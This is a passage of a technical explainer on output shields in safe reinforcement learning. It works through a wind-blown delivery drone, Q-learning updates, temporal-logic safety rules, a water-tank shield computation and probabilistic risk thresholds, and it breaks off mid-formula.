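# Output shielding for AI components: blocking unsafe outputs and using the shield to reward or punish a learner

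## What an output shield does

An output shield is a program that sits between an AI component and the environment in which the component acts. It checks each output against a safety rule, lets permitted outputs through, and blocks or replaces the rest. The component may be a flight controller, a game-playing program or a language model. The check uses only the output and the situation, so it doesn't depend on how the component works inside. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In that setting, the result of the check can also be sent back to the learner as a reward or a punishment.

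### One step of a shielded drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid map. The drone is in cell 4A, and buildings occupy cells 5A and 5B. Its controller outputs "fly north". In still air the drone would reach the free cell 4B, but in the southwest wind it reaches 4B only with probability p and drifts into the building in 5B with probability 1 − p. A shield that allows no risk of collision blocks the command. It cannot substitute "fly east", because that would take the drone into the building in 5A or, with a gust, the one in 5B. The shield must instead use an action that the designer has prepared for such situations, and the article suggests braking or landing.

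North is here the *proposed action* and landing the *executed action*, and the occasion as a whole is an *intervention*. (A well-built shield would have steered the drone away from 4A some moves earlier, since both moves open to it there can end in a building.)

Blocking protects the drone at this step whether or not the controller ever changes. If the controller is still learning, the engineer can also send it a negative number, called an *intervention penalty*, for proposing north, in the hope that it will do so less often in 4A. The penalty affects only later proposals. Blocking and penalties can be used separately. A controller that has finished learning gets only the blocking, while a program that only graded the controller's outputs would penalize it for proposing north but wouldn't stop the drone from hitting the building.

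### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning the learning program goes by the name of *agent*. At each time step it observes the *state* of the environment (here, the drone's cell), picks an *action*, and receives the next state together with a number, the *reward*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the word *punishment* for a negative reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

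return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every pair of state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, choosing north in cell 4A leads to cell 4B with probability p and to cell 5B with probability 1 − p. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start and sees only where it ends up.

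Whoever builds the shield has to know more about the environment than the agent does, but not everything about it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute shields from a simplified MDP that keeps only the features relevant to the safety rule. According to the review article, such an *environment model* for the drone can leave out temperature and the delivery address. It can also leave out the reward, so the same shield would work for a drone that carried parcels and one that photographed roofs.

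Since the agent does not know the probabilities, it has to try actions to find out what they do, which is called *exploration*. *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best so far. In a common compromise, the ε-greedy strategy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

The learning rule that much of the shielding literature uses is Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the convergence proof. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it changes that one entry:

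Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate, and the last term is the best entry in the table for the new state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its agents with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, which will do for an example. The other values here are invented. Say the entry for north in 4A stands at 5, every move costs 1, and the best entry for 4B is 8. If the drone gets through to 4B, the new entry is

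0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 8) = 4.5 + 0.62 = 5.12.

If a gust takes it into the building, and the crash brings a reward of −100 and ends the flight, the new entry is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5.

The Q-learning update uses the best next action in the table, even if the agent takes a different one. Singh et al. therefore class Q-learning as "off-policy", meaning that it can update its estimates using actions other than those executed, whereas an on-policy method learns only from the actions actually taken. This distinction matters for shields because a shield can replace the action the learner proposed, and the designer then has to decide whether the learner should learn about the proposed action or the executed one.

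### Why punishment alone does not prevent unsafe actions

In the example, the entry for north dropped from around 5.12 to −5.5 only after the drone had hit the building. Each update changes only the entry for the action just taken, so a learner that relies on punishment has to do the harmful thing before it can learn to avoid it. Watkins and Dayan prove that Q-learning converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions in their setting. For a drone, this includes repeatedly flying into every wall from every neighbouring cell. The crashes also continue after the agent has learned to rate a direction as terrible. With ε = 0.05 and four directions to choose from, it still picks that direction on about 1.25% of its visits to the cell.

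One might accept all this if training takes place in a simulator and the policy comes out clean at the end. It may not, and the reason need not be poor learning. Let the wind push the drone off course 5% of the time, and keep the invented values. Over many flights the entry for north averages out at

0.95 × 6.2 + 0.05 × (−100) = 0.89.

If landing ends the mission with a reward of 0, flying north is the better action, and a perfectly trained agent will fly north and hit the building one time in twenty. The punishment has to exceed about 118 before landing becomes the better action, or about 614 if the wind strikes only 1% of the time. The designer's choice of punishment sets how much a crash counts against other rewards, but the punishment needed to stop the agent depends on wind probabilities and the value of the rest of the flight, which the designer may not know.

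The review article reports a simulation with much the same outcome. Each grid cell had its own wind direction and a 5% chance that the wind would displace the drone, and the reward function punished collisions. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting one. Punishment alone worked better in the article's other simulation, where a second drone tried to ram the first. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it collided repeatedly while learning, whereas the shielded agent never collided and reached the same reward in a fraction of the time (averages over five runs).

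Making the punishment very large may hurt performance. Alshiekh and colleagues tried a large punishment in a 9×9 grid world with walls and bombs, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order. The unshielded agent with the large punishment fell short of the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with the ordinary punishment and a shielded agent both reached it. This is one comparison in one small grid, so I would not put much weight on the size of the effect, but the direction makes sense because an agent punished heavily near a hazard will tend to avoid useful actions close by.

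Neural networks weaken the case for punishment further. Watkins and Dayan's proof covers a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and they note that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car with a neural network instead of a table. The car had to drive clockwise round a block, and every crash into a wall brought a penalty and a restart. The unshielded car's rewards rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, although it received no penalty for the proposals that the shield corrected.

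With a shield, the agent can receive a negative reward for proposing north while the drone lands safely, so it can learn about the danger without a crash. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, and they conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Where shields came from

The idea of a separate program that forbids as little as possible is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move from one event to the next, such as production lines. The theory calls an event controllable if an outside "supervisor" can disable it, and uncontrollable otherwise. In the drone example, flying north is controllable and the gust is not. The supervisor tracks the events so far and disables any controllable event that would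 let the system violate its specification. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts the history of the theory.

A supervisor could often satisfy the specification simply by disabling everything. A drone that never takes off, for example, cannot crash. Ramadge and Wonham therefore required the supervisor to be "maximally permissive", meaning that it leaves the system as much freedom as the specification allows. One anonymous reviewer of their paper wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted it. Their theory also has a problem that shields inherit, which is that the joint model grows rapidly as components are added. Ten machines with five states each already give about ten million joint states.

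Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced the word "shield" for a small circuit attached to a hardware design too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Whatever else the controller does, both roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. For these two rules the whole shield fits in two lines:

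- The highway gets green if the controller outputs green for it and no emergency vehicle is approaching.
- The farm road gets green if the controller outputs green for it and red for the highway, and no emergency vehicle is approaching.

The shield passes any permitted output through unchanged, because the traffic-light controller may also be balancing traffic flow, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, which the shield doesn't account for. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program at a violation, or delay its actions until they had proved safe. But a traffic light has to show something at every moment, so the shield must correct an unsafe output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

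Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a 2017 preprint, which appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2018. They placed the shield either before the agent's choice, where it lists the safe actions (a *pre-shield*), or after it, where it corrects the choice (a *post-shield*). They also argued that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, provided that the way it corrects actions does not change over time. Unlike the traffic light, a learning agent can learn from a correction, so its designers must decide what it should learn.

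Pranger and Könighofer describe shielding as well studied but little used in reinforcement learning, and they blame the tools and the modelling. Most experimenters work in Python, but Tempest, the only shield-synthesis tool for probabilistic environments that they know of, ran mainly from the command line. Users also had to write the environment model in a specialist language that few of them had learned. Their Python library is meant to solve the tool problem, and it also builds models automatically for one family of grid worlds.

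### Reward shaping, cost constraints and blocking

The review article sorts safe reinforcement learning into three families: changing the reward, adding a cost function, and blocking actions. The difference between them is easy to see with a cost c that is 1 at a crash and 0 otherwise.

*Reward shaping* multiplies the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtracts it from the reward, so the agent maximises the expected sum of r − λ·c. The punishment in the earlier example is reward shaping with λ = 100. The method is easy to add to almost any learner and needs no model of the environment, but the agent will accept crashes whenever the extra deliveries earn more reward than the penalty the designer has set.

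A *cost constraint* keeps the two sums separate. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of c at or below a limit d. The designer can state how much harm is tolerable instead of guessing how to weigh harm against reward. But the limit usually applies to an average, so with d = 0.01 per flight, a policy that crashes once in a hundred flights satisfies the constraint. And if the agent has to estimate the cost from its own experience, it still needs crashes to learn from.

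*Blocking* restricts the agent's actions without changing its reward. The agent still maximises expected reward, but in each state only the actions that pass the shield can reach the environment. This restriction applies from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random, and holds however badly the agent learns. The shield guarantees that no harm occurs if the designer can rule it out altogether, and otherwise bounds its probability.

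Blocking requires someone to supply, in advance, at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach, but regard it as unavoidable because without such a model there is no way to tell which actions to allow. The shield's guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model marks a dangerous cell as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly there. A shield computed from a map also can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. Blocking can also slow learning, because an agent that never sees the unsafe states may generalise less well about the safe ones.

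An engineer can combine these methods. The agents in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* train behind a shield and also receive a penalty for safety violations, whose size varies by environment. The experimenters count unsafe episodes separately from the reward. This is useful because a low total reward can come from one crash or from many slow but harmless flights.

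## Stating the safety rule and computing which outputs to block

To build a shield, a designer has to write down what must never happen, describe how the environment can respond to each action, and use both to work out which actions to forbid in each situation. Alshiekh and colleagues work through these steps for a hot-water tank, an example small enough to check by hand.

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open and not at all while it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, a rate the controller cannot influence. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. A learning agent operates the valve and tries to learn which levels save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

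### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The sentence about the valve leaves it open whether the three seconds include the one in which the valve moves. Designers avoid such doubts by writing the rule in a formal language, most often *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Time runs in steps, here of one second, and a formula is true or false of a *trace*, the record of everything that happens from the first step onwards. LTL has the usual connectives (∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time:

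- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

The rule for the tank needs only G and X:

```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
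```

Under the third line, if the valve is open at any step and closed at the next, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. It therefore stays closed for at least three seconds in a row, counting the one in which it closed. The last line sets the same condition for opening.

This formula is a *safety specification*, meaning that every trace that breaks it does so irreparably within a finite number of steps. If the tank overflows in the twelfth second, the trace has broken the rule whatever happens later. The simplest safety specifications are conditions on a single moment, such as the two limits on the water level. Others relate several moments, like the valve conditions, or a rule from the grid world that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Deadlines are also safety specifications, because a failure is clear once the time has run out. *Shields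 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

### From the formula to a game

To check the valve conditions, a program has to remember how long the valve has kept its setting. A *safety automaton* stores this information in a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads the trace. Known algorithms can construct one from any LTL safety formula. For the valve, the states only have to distinguish whether it has been open for one second, two, or three or more, and likewise for closed. If the valve moves too early, the rule is broken and the automaton goes to an error state.

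Some rules, such as limits on how fast a quantity may change, require the automaton to store more information. If the designer of the tank also wanted to cap the rise in level per second, the automaton would have to store the previous level. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives two algorithms for such rules, but both list the states one by one, so storing more information increases computing time.

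The *environment model* describes how the water level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre per second. The model leaves out the heater, and it includes which changes are possible but not how probable they are. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must allow everything the real tank can do, although it may allow more.

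The next step is to combine the automaton and the model into a system called the *product*, whose states record both the water level and how long the valve has kept its setting. For the tank, the product has 602 states, which fits six valve histories times a hundred levels, plus two special states. One is the error state. The other, which the paper calls the "paradise state", represents behaviour that the model excludes, such as a leak that drains five litres in a second. The construction counts reaching this state as a win for the controller, because a shield can guarantee safety only for tanks that behave as the model describes. The shield then permits every action, so it would be wise to treat entering this state as an alarm.

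Alshiekh and colleagues then treat the product as a game between two players, the system (the controller with its shield) and the environment. In every round, the environment picks the next water level from those the model allows, and the system then opens or closes the valve. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state. The environment player represents the worst case, so a strategy that beats it works for any inflow and outflow within the limits.

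### Working backwards from the violations

A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation from it whatever the system does. To find these states, the algorithm starts with the set of states in which the rule is already broken. In each round, it adds every state where the environment can respond to every system action with a move that leads into the set. It stops when a round adds nothing.

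As an exercise, the tank's level can be measured in whole litres. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed. A level of 0 litres, or of 100 or more, breaks the rule.

**Round 1.** Levels 98 and 99 are dangerous if the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, because the system can't close it yet and another 2 litres would bring the level to 100 or 101. The same levels are harmless if the valve has been open for three seconds or more, because the system can close it. Level 1 is dangerous if the valve has been closed for one or two seconds, because it has to stay closed and the last litre may drain away.

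**Round 2.** Levels 96 and 97 are dangerous when the valve has been open for one second. The valve must stay open, so a second later the level may be 98 or 99 with the valve open for two seconds, which we found dangerous in round 1. Likewise, level 2 with the valve closed for one second is dangerous because it can lead to level 1 with the valve closed for two.

**Round 3.** The system can reach the states added in round 2 only by opening the valve at 94 or above, or closing it at 3 or below. But it can move the valve only after three seconds in the old setting, and at that point it can also leave the valve alone. This round therefore adds no states, and the computation ends.

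| Valve setting so far | What the three-second rule allows next | Dangerous levels |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | Stay open | 96 to 99 |
| Open for 2 seconds | Stay open | 98 and 99 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Stay open or close | None |
| Closed for 1 second | Stay closed | 1 and 2 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | Stay closed | 1 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Stay closed or open | None |

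Only nine states are dangerous, which agrees with the paper's remark that all but a few states of the game are winning. The remaining safe states form the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action if every result the model allows is in the winning region, and blocks it otherwise.

This explains the limit of 93 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres at 2 litres per second. The level can therefore reach 99 from 93, which is allowed, but it can reach 100 from 94, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve also commits it for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres. Since closing it at level 3 may empty the tank, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, which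 leaves at least 1 litre.

Whether the shield blocks an output depends on the valve's history as well as the level. At level 95, it blocks "open" if the valve has been closed, but allows it if the valve has been open for three seconds, because the system can close the valve a second later.

At 94 litres the tank may never overflow, even if the valve opens. But if the valve had opened a second earlier and the shield didn't act until 98 litres, it would have to either break the three-second rule or risk an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The delivery drone in cell 4A is already too close to the buildings, and the review article's version of the game marks that cell as dangerous in the first round. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three moves, and the shield keeps the drone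 out of those too.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. On a desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues synthesised the tank's shield in less than a second and the 9×9 grid world's in two seconds. In larger applications, the joint model grows rapidly, a problem already encountered in supervisory control.

A designer could compute a single winning strategy instead of the winning region, for example "open the valve below 20 and close it above 30". This would keep the tank safe, but a shield built on it would interfere whenever the agent preferred a level of 60. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs and reports that the winning region is slower to compute but less intrusive. It adds that with ordinary LTL, a shield built on one strategy would dictate every output regardless of what the agent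 proposed.

### Why the shield is correct, and why it blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove the shield correct by induction over time steps. The system starts in the winning region. From every state in the region, at least one action keeps the system there whatever the environment does, so the shield always has an action to permit. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the region. No state in the region breaks the rule, so a violation can occur only after the environment does something that the model excludes. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

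The proof has three assumptions that a builder should check:

- The model must be conservative. (How to build a shield when it isn't is a separate problem.)
- The shield must receive correct readings. If the gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will let the valve open.
- The starting state must lie in the winning region, which can be empty. If the valve had to keep each setting for sixty seconds instead of three, one opening could add 120 litres, while a valve that never opened could let the tank run dry. No shield exists for such a rule, and the designer would have to relax it.

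To learn well, the agent should also see the shield's state, which here is how long the valve has kept its setting. Otherwise the shield will sometimes permit and sometimes block the same action at the same level, for no reason the agent can observe. Alshiekh and colleagues assume the agent sees this state when they argue that learning still converges. They drop this requirement for rules about single moments if the agent's observation already determines the state of the model.

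*Minimal interference* is the claim that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action after some history, then the environment could force a violation after that action using only replies the model allows. The violation would come after finitely many steps because the rule is a safety specification. Another environment could have produced the same history but give every reply the model allows a positive probability. In that environment, the action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did next. The history and the model don't determine which of the two environments the shield is in, so it has to block the action.

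This proves only that the shield is minimal for a given model. Suppose that in the real tank the outflow never falls below half a litre per second. Three seconds of filling would then add at most 4.5 litres, so opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but a shield computed from the original model would still block it. A more precise model would give the agent more freedom, but it would also make the game larger and require more work from the designer.

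Under this argument, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation also counts the same as a likely one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the classical shield as maximally permissive when the rule is all-or-nothing, but overly conservative when some risk is acceptable. Probabilistic shields permit actions up to a chosen level of risk.

### Shielded learning against a worst-case opponent

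Alshiekh and colleagues tested the tank's shield with Q-learning and SARSA, a similar on-policy method. In their simulation, the heater's energy use had several local minima, so the agent could settle on a suboptimal water level. Both methods found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much faster with it.

The safety problem is harder in the review article's simulation with a second drone that tries to ram the agent's drone. The winning region contains only positions from which the agent's drone can escape every possible pursuit. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violating safety and a small penalty for each step. It learns with a version of proximal policy optimization, a common method for training neural networks, that accepts a list of forbidden actions. The experimenters kept the default settings.

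The shielded agent never collided in its five runs, but this was guaranteed because the simulated drones moved as allowed by the model the experimenters had used to compute the shield. The experiment's main finding is that the agent learned much faster with the shield. According to the review article, the hard part of this task is avoiding the second drone, and since the shield does that, the agent only has to learn the route. Pranger and Könighofer report the same pattern in another grid world, where the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With a shield that tolerated no risk, their agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary throughout.

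The shield took over most of what made these small grids difficult, so we should not expect the same speed-up everywhere. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that played the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out and may not surface without a diver on board while it still has enough oxygen. The shielded agent kept both rules but learned no better or worse than the unshielded one. The worst-case assumption can also reduce performance. If the second drone were only flying a fixed route, a shield built for a pursuer would close off many harmless cells.

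### Rules about numbers

The tank exercise used whole litres, which kept the game finite. Many controllers read and output real numbers, such as speeds or steering angles, but ordinary LTL formulas are built only from statements that are true or false. *LTL modulo theories* also allows comparisons between numbers inside the formula. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate it with an integer input x and an integer output y. Whenever x is below 10, the next y must be greater than 9, and whenever x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the component's outputs are 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs satisfy both requirements. At the fifth step, y must be greater than 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

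To compute such a shield, Rodríguez and colleagues replace each comparison with a true-or-false variable. They then add a formula recording which combinations of true and false the system can produce for each kind of input. With x below 10, for instance, no y can be both greater than 9 and at most x. The result is an ordinary LTL formula, and its game is finite, like the tank's. When the shield corrects an output, a constraint solver finds a number that fits the chosen combination, and it can look for the one closest to the component's original output.

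They tested this on a robot in a grid world, adding random noise to its position to make the inputs real numbers. They trained 500 agents and kept only those with a success rate of at least 98% over more than 100 consecutive trials, but none of the trained agents had a collision rate of zero. In the main comparison, which ran ten agents for 100 episodes each, the shield reduced collision rates of 1% to 6% to zero. The success rate never fell, and for one agent it rose from 86% to 91%. The shield added between 182% and 251% to the running time. That would matter in a fast control loop, though the percentages partly reflect how little computation a small grid-world agent needs. In a separate test on 13 specifications, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output.

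More expressive rules can make the computation impossible. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no algorithm can solve every synthesis problem in LTL modulo theories. Even a short rule such as "y must always be greater than the previous x" compares values from different time steps, and the general problem for rules that do this is undecidable. The paper therefore uses a fragment of the logic without such comparisons. Designers can sometimes work around the restriction by writing the physics into the rule, as in "open the valve only if level + 6 < 100", which refers only to the present level.

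*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) uses a different method for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete events, such as a bouncing ball. It divides the possible positions and velocities into a grid of cells and decides which actions to allow in each cell. Deciding this exactly would require solving reachability questions for infinitely many states, which is undecidable for systems this general, so the tool checks a finite number of points in each cell. This makes it automatic and widely applicable, but the result is approximate because a dangerous point may lie between the ones checked. The induction that proves the tank's shield correct does not apply here without further argument.

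### Rules that a safety specification cannot express

In the grid-world test of Rodríguez and colleagues, the shielded robots no longer collided with anything, but they did not always reach the goal. One reason the paper gives is that a robot prevented from colliding may go round in a loop instead, which a rule against collisions permits.

For the delivery drone, the designer might want to add F arrive, "the drone eventually arrives". This is a *liveness property*, not a safety specification, because no finite part of a flight can prove that the drone has broken the rule. However long it has been circling, it could still arrive later. The backward computation therefore has no violating states to start from.

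A deadline is often the simplest remedy, since "arrive within 30 minutes" is a safety specification. But the shield must then guarantee the deadline even in the worst case. If the model allows headwinds that could delay the drone by an hour, the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

A shield can also keep the drone able to arrive without ensuring that it does. For example, it can stop the drone from draining its battery on the way. According to the review article, this may be enough if the agent keeps exploring, as an ε-greedy learner does, because it will eventually try every action the shield allows. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to rules that require a system to reach several goals repeatedly, as long as the environment keeps meeting certain conditions. Its shield blocks actions that could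 trap the system in a loop that never reaches one of the goals. But an agent that doesn't explore can still put off the goals indefinitely while staying inside the winning region.

To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, the shield has to push the agent towards it, but it isn't obvious when. However long the shield waits, the agent might have gone there by itself a moment later, making the intervention unnecessary.

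Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this by increasing the pressure gradually. Their shield covers the *ω-regular* properties, a large class of rules about infinite traces that includes safety, liveness and combinations of the two. It works on a finished policy that assigns a probability to each action. From the rule and the graph of possible moves, an algorithm computes a *strategy template*, which contains up to three kinds of constraint:

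- *Unsafe* actions, which the agent must never take.
- *Co-live* actions, which it may take only a finite number of times.
- *Live groups*, sets of actions from which it must choose again and again if it keeps returning to the states where they are available.

At each step the shield changes the policy's probabilities. It sets the probability of an unsafe action to 0. For a co-live action it subtracts g·n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action. For an action in a live group it adds g·n, where n is the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of the group's actions. It then rescales the results to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The *enforcement parameter* g (γ in the paper, where it is not a discount factor) sets how fast these adjustments grow with n.

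An invented example shows how this works. At a junction, a robot's policy turns towards the charging station with probability 0.02 and carries on working with probability 0.98. Let g = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After five visits without a turn to the charger, the probability of turning is

(0.02 + 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.35,

and after twenty it is about 0.67. If the robot still hasn't turned when the counter reaches 186, the probability of carrying on has dropped to 0.05. The shield then removes that option, and the robot has to turn. Once it has done so, the counter returns to zero.

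This construction guarantees that the robot satisfies the rule, but minimal interference must be redefined, because no finite history shows that an intervention was necessary. Anand and colleagues prove that, with suitable g and θ, shielding makes any history of a given length that could still lead to success at most slightly less likely than it was under the original policy. They also show that the shielded policy can earn almost as much reward as the original. For the average reward over an endless run, this result requires that the agent can get from every state to every other.

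When the shield interferes little, the wait to reach the goal is long. They point out that in such an environment, a policy that gives every action some probability will visit the goal infinitely often even without a shield, though perhaps very rarely. In practice, the shield adds control over how often those visits happen. They measured this on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a robot for reward alone, then had it visit a goal region repeatedly during 100,000 steps. At a similar level of reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than one whose policy they had made more random. A larger g brought more visits and less reward, particularly when the goal was far from the rewarding cells. They could not compare their method with the two closest earlier ones because those tools weren't available.

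The template requires a graph of the environment, but not its probabilities. *Runtime Consultants* (2025) proposes an alternative for both safety and liveness that makes no assumptions about the system's structure. This alternative can also score how robustly a run satisfies the property, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The score gives more weight to behaviour that keeps recurring than to behaviour at the start of the run.

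Anand and colleagues also tried their shield on a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes, but it would not correct a soft landing beside the pad. They therefore laid a grid over the continuous states and used a liveness rule to guide the lander to the pad.

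## Setting a risk limit when no output is certain to be safe

A worst-case shield guards against every move the model allows, however improbable. For the water tank this required few restrictions, because only nine states were dangerous. But if the model also lets the valve jam permanently, perhaps once in a million operations, the environment player can jam it at any time. A valve stuck open may flood the tank and a valve stuck closed may drain it, so every state is dangerous and no shield exists. Leaving the fault out of the model would make a shield possible, but its guarantee would no longer hold once the valve jammed. For sensors and actuators that occasionally fail, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes including the probability of each failure in the model and keeping the probability of harm low.

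### Harm within a fixed number of steps

A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the probability of harm within h steps is at most a chosen threshold, assuming the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one allowed action.

The number h is the *horizon*. Without it, the valve would still leave the shield with no output it could allow, because a fault that has the same small chance at every operation will eventually happen with probability 1. The review article suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

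Write R(s, a, h) for the risk of action a in state s, counting the action itself as the first of the h steps, and m(s, h) for the lowest risk available in s. Then:

```
m(s, h) = 1                             if s is unsafe
m(s, 0) = 0                             if s is not unsafe
R(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)   (sum over next states s′)
m(s, h) = the smallest R(s, a, h)       over all actions a
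```

A program computes the values for one step, then for two, and so on up to h. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

The review article gives these equations for cells 4A and 3A of the drone grid, with the wind's probability left open. Take a 5% chance of a gust and, to complete the example, put another building in 5C. With one step to go, flying north from 4A ends in a building with probability 0.05 and flying east does so with certainty, so m(4A, 1) = 0.05. Cell 4B has the same value, since a gust there can carry the drone into 5C. No building is within one step of 3A or 3B, so their value is 0. For two steps:

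```
R(4A, north, 2) = 0.95 · m(4B, 1) + 0.05 · m(5B, 1) = 0.0475 + 0.05   = 0.0975
R(3A, north, 2) = 0.95 · m(3B, 1) + 0.05 · m(4B, 1) = 0      + 0.0025 = 0.0025
R(3A, east,  2) = 0.95 · m(4A, 1) + 0.05 · m(4B, 1) = 0.0475 + 0.0025 = 0.05
```

With a threshold of 0, the shield blocks both moves in 3A, although flying north leads to a crash only once in 400 attempts. A threshold of 0.03 allows north and blocks east, and a threshold of 0.05 allows both.

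If the drone now flies east, it will probably reach 4A, where the shield assesses risk over a new two-step horizon. Every action there carries a risk of at least 0.0975, so none meets the threshold of 0.05. A probabilistic shield can let the agent leave the winning region, which a worst-case shield never does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a probabilistic shield, acknowledges that the agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds. A longer horizon helps. Over three steps, the risk of flying east from 3A is above 0.09, so the shield blocks that action.

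Some designers drop the horizon and compute the probability of ever coming to harm. This makes sense when the agent can get out of reach of the hazard and stay there, as a parked drone can. Without a horizon, the computation has no last round, so a program that stops after many rounds underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk, and they use variants of the algorithm that supply one.

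### When every action is over the limit

A fixed limit such as 0.05 is an *absolute* threshold. In cell 4A it blocks every action the drone could take, so the designer has to provide a fallback. In such states, the tool by Pranger and Könighofer allows the action with the lowest risk, even though that risk exceeds the limit. In 4A, the drone would fly north at a risk of 0.0975.

A *relative* threshold compares each action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used a shield called a δ-shield, with a horizon of 10 steps, for the game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build on this work and allow an action if

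δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk in this state),

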